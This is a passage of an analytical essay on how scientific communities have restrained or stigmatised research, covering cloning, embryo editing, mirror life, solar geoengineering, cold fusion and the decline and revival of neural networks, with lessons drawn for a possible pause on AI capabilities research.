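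The 1974 pause is an imperfect comparison for a pause on AI capabilities research because AI researchers don't know what would allow them to resume. Biologists could weaken a bacterium so that it died outside the laboratory, and test whether it did. AI researchers have no agreed equivalent for a system much more capable than today's. They could still set a date to review the evidence, as Berg's committee did, but a company that expected the review to fail would have the same reason as Joliot to go first.

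## Work most biologists agreed not to do: human cloning, heritable editing and mirror life

As far as anyone knows, nobody has brought a cloned human baby to term, although scientists have been able to clone mammals from adult cells since 1996. Most of the biologists who condemned human cloning wanted it never to happen, whereas those who paused gene splicing in 1974 expected to resume within months. It is hard to say how much biologists' disapproval has helped prevent human cloning, because laws, biological obstacles and low demand also made it less likely.

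### Human cloning after Dolly

In February 1997, Ian Wilmut and colleagues at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. They had removed the DNA from an egg and fused the egg with a cell from an adult ewe's udder. Almost all scientists, churches and governments condemned the idea of cloning people, and so did Wilmut. Within two weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked privately funded researchers to refrain from it voluntarily. The commission for which Cook-Deegan wrote his history of earlier moratoria recommended a legal ban with an expiry date. A UNESCO declaration against reproductive cloning followed in November, a European protocol in January 1998 and a British law in 2001.

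The United States is a useful test of the norm because no federal law specifically prohibited human reproductive cloning. Even so, no leading American biologist is known to have tried it. The House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate didn't pass one, mainly because senators disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Some states did ban reproductive cloning, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over it.

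A few people on the edge of the profession said they would clone a human. Richard Seed, a physicist, announced a plan in January 1998, and the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori announced another in 2001. A company linked to the Raelians, a sect that believes aliens created humanity, claimed in December 2002 that a cloned baby had been born, but never produced evidence. This looks like adverse selection, since the people still willing had little scientific standing to lose. But they also lacked the skill. When a technique is very difficult, experts can obstruct it just by not helping the people who want to use it.

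Cloning was also very difficult. The Roslin team made 277 fused eggs to get one lamb. Primates were harder still, and it took until January 2018 for a team in Shanghai to report two healthy monkeys cloned by the same general method. To get those two, the team used cells from a fetus and implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. Copying a living person would require adult cells. When the team used those, it implanted 181 embryos in 42 surrogates, and the only two monkeys born soon died. A doctor with that success rate would need dozens of women to volunteer, most of whom would miscarry or never become pregnant, and there might be no living child at the end. Many doctors would refuse to do that even if they had no objection to clones.

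Few people wanted a clone badly enough to take such risks. Most infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs or sperm. Animal cloning became a business where customers wanted copies and colleagues didn't object much. A company in Texas clones pet dogs for about $50,000, and breeders clone champion polo ponies. Human cloning might also have become safer if doctors had been free to practise it, so the norm may have helped to preserve the technical obstacle. Still, the case is weak evidence about whether stigma can hold back something many people want to buy.

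### The 14-day limit on embryos

Researchers who grow human embryos in the laboratory had a much clearer rule. A US government ethics board proposed in 1979 that nobody should grow one for more than 14 days after fertilization. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. At about that age, a faint line called the primitive streak appears where the body will form, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Fourteen days works well as a clear limit because anyone can count the days, though one could argue for an earlier or later stage.

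For most of its history, the 14-day limit didn't restrict researchers in practice, because they couldn't keep an embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. Then in 2016, groups in Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York reported growing embryos for 12 or 13 days, and both stopped before the limit. British law required the Cambridge group to obey it, but no such law applied to the New York group, so its decision is unusually good evidence that a professional norm can work without a law. However, the New York group gave up only a few more days of data by stopping.

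Scientists began calling for a change to the 14-day limit on growing human embryos as soon as they could reach it. In 2019, two teams in China kept monkey embryos alive to about day 20, which suggested that human embryos could survive longer too. In May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many universities and journals follow, took growth beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited work. It set no new limit, but called for public discussion and said that special committees could consider individual experiments where the public and the law allowed it. The society's main reason was that scientists know very little about the two weeks after day 14, when organs begin to form and many pregnancies fail.

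People who think embryos have little moral status will see this as a sensible revision, while others will see a norm that was relaxed the first time it was inconvenient. Both groups should be careful about treating the rule as a 42-year success, because researchers had the means to break it for only about five of those years. The British law lasted longer than the professional norm because the society could change its guidelines without a vote in Parliament.

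### He Jiankui and the people who knew

Around 2013, the DNA-cutting tool CRISPR made it plausible to edit the genes of a human embryo, a change that later generations could inherit through the child's eggs or sperm. In March 2015, two groups of scientists published warnings. Edward Lanphier, who ran a gene-editing company, and several colleagues asked scientists not to edit human embryos at all. They feared that public anger would spread to treatments that affect only the patient. The other group, which included Berg and the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna, discouraged only attempts to make babies from edited embryos. That December, the organizers of an international summit in Washington agreed with the second group. They supported laboratory research but said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" to a pregnancy until the method was safe and society broadly agreed.

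The norm against heritable editing allowed for it to be lifted under certain conditions, and people soon disagreed about whether those conditions had been met. In 2017, a committee of the US national academies reported that clinical trials might become acceptable for serious diseases under strict rules. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, used the report to help justify his own project. In November 2018, he announced that he had edited a gene in two embryos to make them resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born.

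*The CRISPR Babies* (*Distillations*, 2025) describes scientists asking what medical need justified editing the girls' embryos. There was little need, because although the girls' father had HIV, doctors could already wash a man's sperm to prevent him from passing on the virus.

Several American scientists had known at least part of the plan. Matthew Porteus of Stanford heard about it early in 2018, told He Jiankui that it was reckless, and thought he had talked him out of it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of a pregnancy that April and replied that he would rather not hear more. Stephen Quake and the ethicist William Hurlbut, both at Stanford, also knew of He's intentions and raised concerns with him. None of them told the public. Stanford later cleared its staff of misconduct.

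These people disapproved, and most of them said so to the person concerned, but they had no rule about what to do next. Some felt bound by confidentiality, and it wasn't obvious whom to tell. As in the UCSF breach of 1977, no metanorm supported the norm. In 2021, a World Health Organization committee recommended a confidential way to report such work.

Journalists exposed the experiment too late to stop it, because the twins had already been born. Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* found a description of the trial in a Chinese registry and published the story on 25 November 2018. The Associated Press, which had been preparing its own report with access to the project, followed within hours. He Jiankui had hired a publicist and recorded videos, so he evidently meant to announce the experiment soon. In one video, he recalled the panic over Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, in 1978.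 Britain's Medical Research Council had refused to fund the IVF work, but parents wanted it, the baby was healthy, and the technique's surviving pioneer won a Nobel Prize in 2010. A scientist who expects his own work to be accepted in the same way has less reason to fear his colleagues' disapproval.

Scientists condemned He Jiankui's experiment almost unanimously, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegally practising medicine. China had no criminal law specifically against creating gene-edited babies until 2021. Because his university and the court also punished him severely, it's impossible to say how much his colleagues' anger alone would have deterred others.

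### The moratorium that governments never adopted

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries asked governments to commit to a moratorium on making gene-edited babies, lasting perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted others and judged that its society broadly agreed. Berg signed this too, 45 years after his letter on gene splicing.

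The proposal attracted support, but no international agreement followed. Doudna and some others preferred strict conditions, partly because they thought a moratorium would be hard to enforce or to lift. The American and British academies set up a commission to describe how heritable editing might one day proceed safely. Despite this disagreement, almost everyone involved opposed making gene-edited babies at that time. By 2020, 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited it and none expressly allowed it, according to a count by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues.

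Some people were still willing to try heritable editing. In 2019, Denis Rebrikov, a biologist in Moscow, said he wanted to edit embryos and implant them, but no births from his work are known. In April 2026, WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* counted only three known gene-edited children, all from He's experiment.

### Investors arrive

Since 2025, American entrepreneurs have openly tried to turn embryo editing into a business. In August 2025, Cathy Tie announced a company called Manhattan Project, later Manhattan Genomics, and told NPR (2025) that it would work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". Undark (2026) names two other companies, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, and describes the commercial push as accelerating.

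Two of the three companies closed quickly. Bootstrap Bio's chief executive told WIRED that it ran out of money because too few investors were interested, despite promising laboratory results. Manhattan Genomics lasted about four months before its founders fell out. Stigma may have kept investors away from Bootstrap, but a product that is illegal to use and years from being safe is also a poor investment, so we can't tell from this case how much stigma mattered.

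Preventive had no such trouble raising money, starting with $30 million from backers including Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and Sam Altman of OpenAI. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter told KQED that its executives had privately spoken of a couple interested in taking part. The founder denied this and said the company would do enough preclinical research before bringing any baby to term. Investors are a weaker barrier than grant panels because a few wealthy people can fund a small company regardless of what most scientists think.

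The law is a stronger brake. Companies need the FDA's permission before trying a new technology on people, and federal law forbids the agency from accepting any application that involves editing embryos, as the Harvard lawyer Glenn Cohen explained in Jewish World Review. Privately funded editing in the laboratory remains legal, so the companies can improve the method, hire staff and look for patients while they wait for the rule to change.

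Scientific societies responded by restating the norm. In May 2025, three organizations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable human genome editing. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) cited weak evidence of safety, a lack of ethical agreement, and few uses while other treatments were improving rapidly. The statement has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*). The societies reaffirmed it that November in response to reports about the companies (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). Smith and Hunt made the case again in August 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*.

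The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) says the three societies represent biotechnology organizations as well as scientists and patients. Lanphier was chairman of the alliance when he published his warning in 2015. Firms that edit the genes of living patients have a commercial reason to distance themselves from embryo editing, because a scandal over it could hurt them. The norm therefore has rich and well-informed supporters within the same industry. A campaign against AI capabilities research would have more trouble recruiting such allies, since frontier AI companies sell the results of that research.

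Some scientists seem to be changing their minds, or at least admitting what they already thought. In an article that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced, a reporter described starting to hear from researchers who favoured a more liberal approach but were mostly too timid to say so publicly. One of them, a biotechnology investor, agreed that it was more humane to cure a disease earlier. This fits Kuran's account of hidden opinions, though a reporter's contacts can't show how common the view is.

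The technical argument for waiting is also getting weaker. In June 2026, *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported embryo experiments with base editing, a newer technique that often works better than earlier CRISPR methods. Tie's next company, Origin Genomics, was by then testing ways to repair disease genes. In September, Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) described the company as trying to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In November, the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argued that ways of reversing an edit undermine the traditional case for a ban, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026).

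At the end of 2026, the legal ban in the United States is still in place and the main societies still want a halt. But the work now has companies operating legally, a few determined investors and respectable people willing to defend it in public, none of which it had in 2019.

### How biologists turned against mirror bacteria

Mirror life doesn't exist yet. Many biological molecules can come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost entirely one form of each, such as right-handed DNA and proteins made from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. It could function on its own, but immune systems identify germs largely by molecular shape and might fail to detect it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it.

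Chemists at Purdue University pointed out this danger in 1992, but few people paid attention. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists, but no immunologists, met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria as one of them. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute as saying, "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool." The foundation then gave $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells, and funders in China and Europe supported related work.

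The doubts about mirror life came from outside the field. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had been studying catastrophic biological risks, began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity, including mirror life. In February 2022, Esvelt described his worries to David Relman, a Stanford specialist in infectious disease, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none of them could reassure him. A larger group then spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to prove that the danger wasn't real.

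Some members of that group had earlier planned to make mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had shared the 2019 grant. Glass had spent much of 20 years on synthetic cells, and told Ornes that he started "feeling ill" as he went through the arguments. Like Berg in 1971, they seem to have stopped out of private conviction, after someone persuaded them of the danger and before there was any norm against the work.

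In December 2024, 38 scientists tried to create a norm against making mirror life. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) said that nobody should make mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. Because the scientists signed together, none of them had to be the first to object. Several would have been among the people most likely to build a mirror cell, so a junior researcher could hardly dismiss them as jealous or ignorant.

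Adamala and colleagues also rejected Asilomar's compromise of working with weakened bacteria. They point out that someone could fairly easily remove such a safeguard once a mirror bacterium existed, or use the published method to make one without the safeguard.

### What followed the appeal

The appeal affected both research plans and funding. According to Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, researchers have scaled back or abandoned projects, and the signatories don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Several American funders have refused to pay for such work. Britain's main public research funder did less, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. An ethics committee of UNESCO recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

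Scientists discussed mirror life at Asilomar in February 2025, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June, and in Manchester and at the US National Academies that autumn. Participants at Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. In March 2026, a board of scientific advisers to the United Nations warned that its parts were becoming easier to make. According to a summary by United Nations University, the board argued for agreeing on red lines well before mirror life becomes feasible. Another meeting was due in Singapore in autumn 2026.

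No major scientific body had declared a moratorium on mirror-life research by February 2026. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed, because promising not to do research that leads directly to mirror life seemed "a simple ask".

There are no mirror bacteria today because nobody knows how to build one, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the capability perhaps ten to 30 years away. The appeal plausibly led people who were working towards one to stop. If so many of them hadn't explained their reasons, it could be hard to tell whether they stopped because of the appeal or because the project was very difficult.

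### The argument over mirror ribosomes

Almost no one defends making a mirror organism, but there is dispute about how many of the steps leading to one a norm should forbid. Adamala and colleagues would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a large enough set of mirror proteins to build a cell, and would consider monitoring purchases of some ingredients. They would add no new restrictions on ordinary work with mirror molecules, which can be used as long-lasting drugs because the body doesn't easily break them down.

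A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could make mirror proteins much more efficiently than chemists can. It would also supply one of the hardest missing parts of a mirror cell, and Adamala told Ornes that the rest of the path to such a cell would then be fairly straightforward. Speakers at a National Academies workshop suggested the mirror ribosome as a possible red line, while others thought guidelines were premature or expected natural barriers to prevent progress to a living organism.

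Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, thinks this would restrict too much research. He sees a large gap between making a useful molecular machine and making a living cell, which he considers far beyond present science. *Mirror Life* (2025) refers to his September 2025 commentary in *Nature*, in which he argued against stopping research on mirror molecules. A wider ban would affect Zhu's field most, so his opposition is unsurprising, but working in that field also means he knows the research better than most of the people who want to restrict it.

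Others doubt the danger itself. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Critics also point out that some sugars on the surface of cells already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and that immune systems recognize both. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), the materials scientist Richard Robinson says nobody knows whether a mirror organism would survive outside carefully controlled conditions.

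Researchers can test part of the case against mirror life without building anything dangerous, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. Fady's centre has listed such experiments and offers grants for them. A norm that can be tested this way has an advantage over one that nobody knows how to check against evidence. A reassuring result could loosen the rule, and an alarming one would give Zhu's colleagues a better reason to accept it. But Esvelt argues that no gain could justify even a small risk of losing everything, and someone who reasons that way will need very strong evidence of safety before relaxing the rule.

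### The advantage of acting early

Mirror life was easier to renounce than embryo editing, mainly because few people would lose anything by giving it up. No patients were waiting for it. Its main practical use was manufacturing mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. The researchers who gave it up could work on ordinary synthetic cells instead and keep their jobs, laboratories and reputations. A company with $30 million and a staff can't change direction as easily, and it can pay people to argue that the rule is out of date.

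Technical difficulty also helps these norms hold. As long as a project needs years of public money and several kinds of expert, a handful of funders can stop it by refusing to fund it. With each advance, a defector needs the cooperation of fewer people. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the UN's advisers expect progress with mirror molecules to lower the cost of creating mirror life and widen the range of people who might try.

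Early agreement does not guarantee that a norm will hold. The 14-day limit also came decades before anyone could break it, and the stem-cell society relaxed it within five years of scientists nearly reaching it. An early norm gives people time to put stronger barriers in place, such as funding rules, checks on suppliers and laws, before there is an industry to oppose them, but they often waste that time. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many of the people involved felt it was too early to act on mirror life, and asked what signs would show that it no longer was.

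AI companies already have customers, shareholders and thousands of well-paid staff, so the early period is over for AI capabilities research as a whole. The closest equivalent would be a norm against a specific kind of system that nobody has built or sold. Its supporters would face the same problem as with the mirror ribosome, because the research that leads to such a system may also improve the products companies sell now.

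## Stigma without a formal ban: solar geoengineering, cold fusion and neural networks

Most countries with a policy on cloning or embryo editing prohibit it, so it's hard to tell what biologists' disapproval achieved on its own. Solar geoengineering, cold fusion and neural networks all lost standing among scientists while staying legal almost everywhere. Scientists shunned solar geoengineering mainly because they thought it was dangerous, and cold fusion and neural networks mainly because they thought neither worked.

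### The taboo on cooling the Earth

Solar geoengineering means reflecting a little sunlight back into space to cool the planet. The most studied method would spray fine particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanoes do. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide and cooled the world by up to 0.7°C.

Scientists had discussed solar geoengineering since the 1960s, but very little research was done before the early 2000s, according to Lawrence and Crutzen (2016), *Was Breaking the Taboo on Research on Climate Engineering via Albedo Modification*. Many climate scientists feared that a cheap way to cool the Earth would give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. The climate scientist Jessica Wan gives the same explanation for the taboo in O'Callaghan (2026), *'It's extremely controversial'*. Scientists may also have neglected the idea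 partly because few people saw a need for an emergency measure while cutting emissions still looked manageable.

Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for research on the ozone layer, broke the taboo with a 2006 essay, *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections*. He argued that scientists should study sulfur injections in case governments failed to cut emissions. He told Stafford (2006), in *Should we flood the air with sulfur?*, that he was acting out of "desperation". His colleague Mark Lawrence wrote at the time that several prominent scientists had protested against publishing the essay. Crutzen had little to fear, but a junior researcher with the same opinion would have risked much more.

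Solar geoengineering stayed on the fringes of climate research for several more years, according to *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* in Physics Today. In 2024, Harvard's Salata Institute wrote that studying it was no longer taboo.

### An appeal and an abandoned balloon

In January 2022, opponents tried to rebuild the norm. Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking governments to agree not to use solar geoengineering, to stop funding its development, to ban outdoor experiments and to refuse patents on it. By late 2025, almost 600 academics supported the appeal, according to *Solar geoengineering for profit* (2025), an essay by the appeal's organizers. African governments have also called for non-use three times.

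Funding for solar geoengineering continued despite the appeal. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) counts $19 million worldwide from 2011 to 2015 and $214 million from 2021 to 2025. Even without the $75 million that investors put into one company, Stardust, the later figure is about seven times the earlier one. Funding might have grown faster without the appeal. At roughly $44 million a year, it remains tiny compared with the $15 billion or so that philanthropists alone spent on limiting climate change in 2024.

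Opponents had more success against SCoPEx, an experiment planned by the Harvard scientists Frank Keutsch and David Keith. They wanted to release at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how the dust behaved. In 2021, they proposed a flight over Kiruna in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected that there were "no acceptable reasons" for the project in Sweden or anywhere else. The climate activist Greta Thunberg also criticized the project, and the team called off the flight. Harvard gave up the experiment in March 2024, ten years after its scientists first thought of it.

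Frumkin and Peng report in *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report* that Keith blamed critical news coverage and pressure from activists. He also complained of a "vocal minority" of scientists, but the decisive objections seem to have come from outside the profession. Keith's departure in 2023 to lead a climate engineering programme at the University of Chicago may also have weakened the project.

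Both men continued their careers after the defeat, and Harvard continued its other research on the subject. Releasing particles outdoors was an easier target than modeling them on a computer because it was visible and needed somebody's permission. Keith pointed out that environmental scientists often release materials into the air or water on purpose, but his critics were less concerned about the material itself than about where the experiment might lead.

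Other researchers became more secretive. In April 2024, a team sprayed sea salt from an old aircraft carrier in San Francisco Bay to learn how to brighten clouds. Scientific American's *Geoengineering Test Quietly Launches Salt Crystals into Atmosphere* reports that the organizers avoided announcing the test widely for fear of a backlash. The city of Alameda, where the ship was moored, halted it within weeks, partly because city officials had not known about it.

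### Two companies that went ahead

Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launches weather balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to people who want to offset their emissions. It began in Mexico in 2022 without asking permission. After the Mexican government said it would ban the practice, the company moved to Nevada and California. In 2025, it told the US Environmental Protection Agency that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide in total, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. That is one part in 200 million of what Pinatubo produced. The company was still launching balloons in February 2026, but by December it had only 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

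Stardust Solutions is a much more serious attempt. Three Israeli physicists founded it in 2023, two of them after careers in government nuclear research. They want to sell governments a complete system of particles, aircraft and monitoring equipment. By the end of 2025, the company had received 28% of all known funding for solar geoengineering.

Heatmap News' *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* describes how the company departs from the field's informal rules. Researchers expected universities, governments and non-profit groups to do geoengineering work openly. Stardust works for profit, seeks patents and spent its first years largely out of public view. Keith, who supports geoengineering research and once founded a carbon-capture company, thinks nobody should commercialize geoengineering, because a firm with a product to sell will overstate the benefits and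 understate the risks.

Stardust made scientists sign nondisclosure agreements before they could study its particles. In May 2026, in six papers written mostly with university researchers, it revealed that the particles were half-micron spheres of silica (Hiar, 2026, *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*). So disapproval from leading figures in the field didn't keep other academics from working with the company. Stardust had also tested equipment outdoors without telling the public, using materials such as air-show smoke. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, it planned to expose its particles to stratospheric air inside a modified jet, but was later reported to have no current plans for outdoor tests.

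### Whether stigma drove the work out of universities

People who favour open research on geoengineering could blame its opponents for companies like Stardust, arguing that if universities can't do experiments in public, secretive firms will do them instead.

The evidence mostly doesn't support this. University research grew while the companies were forming, and about half of all funding up to 2025 went to research, mainly at universities. Many of Stardust's roughly 25 employees came from the founders' earlier government projects rather than from climate departments that had turned them away. The founders say they were partly inspired by a 2021 report in which the US National Academies recommended a public research programme, so by their account growing respectability helped bring them into the field. They started the company a year before Harvard cancelled SCoPEx. There is also little sign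 that the work moved to a more permissive country. China has publicly reported only $1.8 million of funding, though information from there is scarce.

The organizers of the non-use appeal blame academic research, noting that Make Sunsets cites well-known geoengineering researchers on its website. They argue that scientists who develop the idea cannot control who uses it. On this view, more open experiments at universities would have given companies more research to use.

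The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that stigma affected people who sought approval much more than those who didn't. Harvard consulted an advisory committee for years and never flew its experiment, while Make Sunsets did not seek approval and says it has launched more than 200 balloons. This is adverse selection among experimenters, though staff and money did not move from one group to the other. It isn't inevitable, since a British government agency now openly funds a few small outdoor experiments as part of a £56.8 million programme.

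Like the embryo-editing companies, Stardust needed only a few willing investors. Its critics may still have influenced it. It has published principles and promises to deploy nothing unless governments lead, though a firm that hopes to sell to governments would also have commercial reasons to make the same promises. Shuchi Talati, who runs a non-profit on geoengineering governance, dismisses rules when the company that writes them also certifies its own compliance.

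Solar geoengineering's standing has continued to recover. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a closed summit on it in Reykjavik. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) attributes this mainly to growing pessimism about limiting warming.

### Cold fusion and the reputation trap

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had run an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, until the deuterium packed into a palladium electrode. They reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Known fusion reactions producing that much heat would also have produced enough radiation to kill them.

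Laboratories around the world rushed to repeat the experiment. Several of the best equipped, including teams at Caltech, MIT and Britain's Harwell laboratory, found nothing. In early May, physicists ridiculed the claim at a meeting in Baltimore. In November, a US government panel advised against a special research programme, although it was open to modest support for careful experiments. Most funders and leading journals lost interest, though nobody banned the work. Fleischmann and Pons moved to a laboratory in France that a company linked to Toyota supported until 1998. A few other researchers carried on with small budgets and held their own conferences.

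The philosopher Huw Price argued in a 2015 essay for the magazine *Aeon* that cold fusion was caught in a "reputation trap". Scientists who take the subject seriously lose standing, so those with standing to lose avoid it. Positive results then come almost entirely from people the profession doesn't trust, which gives everyone else another reason not to read the work. This can happen whether or not the original claim was true. Price thought avoiding the subject was a serious mistake, because even a small chance of cheap, clean energy would justify a proper investigation.

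An obvious objection to Price is that scientists have to ignore most unlikely claims to get anything done. Price's own example shows the risk of taking such claims seriously. In the essay, Price gave some credence to Andrea Rossi, an Italian inventor who said he had a working reactor. Rossi and his American backers were soon suing each other. The backers said the device didn't work, and no independent laboratory has shown that it does.

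Google funded the kind of investigation that Price wanted. From 2015, it spent about $10 million on some 30 researchers, mostly at universities and a national laboratory, who worked with little publicity. They tried to pack palladium with unusually large amounts of deuterium, heated metal powders in hydrogen while precisely measuring the heat, and fired pulses of deuterium plasma at metal wires. In *Nature* in 2019, Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues reported no sign of cold fusion. They said they could not rule it out completely because they had struggled to reach the highest deuterium levels reported in earlier claims.

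In a follow-up published in *Nature* in August 2025, Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia fired deuterium ions into a palladium target and used an electrical cell to load more deuterium into the other side. The extra loading raised the rate of fusion by about 15%. The researchers counted neutrons, which are much better evidence of fusion than small amounts of unexplained heat. But the result doesn't vindicate Fleischmann and Pons, because this was ordinary fusion, driven by fast-moving ions, and the device consumed about 15 watts to produce roughly a billionth of a watt.

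Cold fusion shows that stigma can drive almost all researchers out of a field. A large group of respected scientists returned to it only after 26 years, when a rich company funded them. The case is poor evidence that stigma delays technology, though, because there was probably no technology to delay. Researchers who left gave up very little, and no company was earning money from the method.

### How neural networks fell out of favour

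Neural networks, the basis of nearly all of today's leading AI systems, also had a bad reputation for years. They are a more useful case because they turned out to work.

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to recognize simple patterns. A basic perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Rosenblatt made grand predictions about it, which irritated researchers who preferred to program computers with explicit symbols and rules. In 1969, two of them, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do.

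The simplest example is a perceptron that should answer "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The machine has to satisfy four conditions:

- with both inputs off, the total is 0, so 0 must not exceed t;
- with only the first on, a must exceed t;
- with only the second on, b must exceed t;
- with both on, a + b must not exceed t.

The second and third conditions together imply that a + b is greater than 2t. Since t is at least 0, a + b is also greater than t. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights works.

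A network with an extra layer of units between input and output can solve this problem easily, but nobody then had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would be "sterile", and said this judgment needed investigation. According to the usual story, their book then ended research on neural networks.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and published a more complicated account in 1996. Rosenblatt's group and others already knew many of the limits. Several important groups had begun to leave the subject in the mid-1960s, before the book appeared, because they couldn't train networks with several layers. Meanwhile, the symbolic approach had won the support of the main military funder and was establishing itself at a few leading universities. In Olazaran's view, the book mattered because a newly powerful group used it to declare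 the argument over. Researchers in the 1980s then exaggerated its role, which made their own revival look more impressive.

Minsky and Papert did want to discourage neural network research. Papert admitted in 1988 that there had been some hostility behind the book, and that they thought the research was wasting money and talent. But the field also faced a real technical obstacle at the time, and it lost its best-known champion when Rosenblatt died in an accident in 1971.

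### How the idea survived

Some researchers switched subjects or gave their work a different name. Bernard Widrow of Stanford applied similar learning rules to filters that remove noise and echoes from signals. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, and Stephen Grossberg in Boston kept working on networks, often as models of the brain. Geoffrey Hinton also persisted as a doctoral student in Edinburgh in the 1970s, even though his supervisor had lost faith in the approach.

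Neural network researchers could continue because their work was cheap, requiring only mathematics and a modest computer, and a small group in another country or department didn't depend on the approval of AI researchers at MIT. A new training idea for today's AI systems might survive disapproval in the same way, but a frontier AI company could not fund a billion-dollar training run with a few small grants.

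The best evidence that stigma caused delay is the history of backpropagation, the standard way to train networks with several layers. It works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published the core of the method in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for systems like neural networks in a 1974 Harvard thesis. The method became widely known only in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated its abilities. In a larger and more respected field, someone might well have noticed it ten years earlier.

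An earlier discovery would not have brought modern AI forward by the same ten years. Hinton and two students convinced most sceptics in 2012, when they won an image-recognition contest with a network called AlexNet. Training it took about 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, could perform at most 160 million a second, so it would have needed about a century. The students trained AlexNet in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. They also had 1.2 million labelled photographs, which nobody could have collected before the internet.

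Neural networks became unfashionable again in the late 1990s, though backpropagation was well known by then. Other methods often did better with the data and computers available. A small Canadian programme that Hinton led from 2004 helped keep the remaining researchers together. General-purpose programming tools for graphics cards appeared in 2007, so a bigger community might have produced something like AlexNet perhaps two or three years sooner. Scarce computing power seems to explain most of the delay between 1969 and 2012, and stigma a much smaller part. More popularity might also have encouraged companies to build suitable chips earlier, but they would have been investing in a method with few useful results.

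### "This is wrong" and "this does not work"

A demonstration can refute the claim that a method doesn't work. Within two years of AlexNet's victory, nearly all the leading entries in the same contest used neural networks. In 2013, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton had formed with the two students. Sceptics could adopt neural networks without changing their values. Cold fusion has never had such a demonstration, so its reputation has barely recovered.

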